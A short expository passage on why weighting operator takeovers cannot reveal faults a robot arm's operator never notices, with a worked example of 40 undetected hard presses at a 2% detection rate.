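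Weighting can't recover a fault that never leads to a takeover. If the arm presses 40 gears on too hard and the operator can't see it, there are no takeovers to weight, so the estimated number of hard presses is zero. A fault that is only occasionally detectable can also be missing from the log. If the operator has a 2% chance of detecting each hard press, all 40 would go unchallenged 45% of the time.
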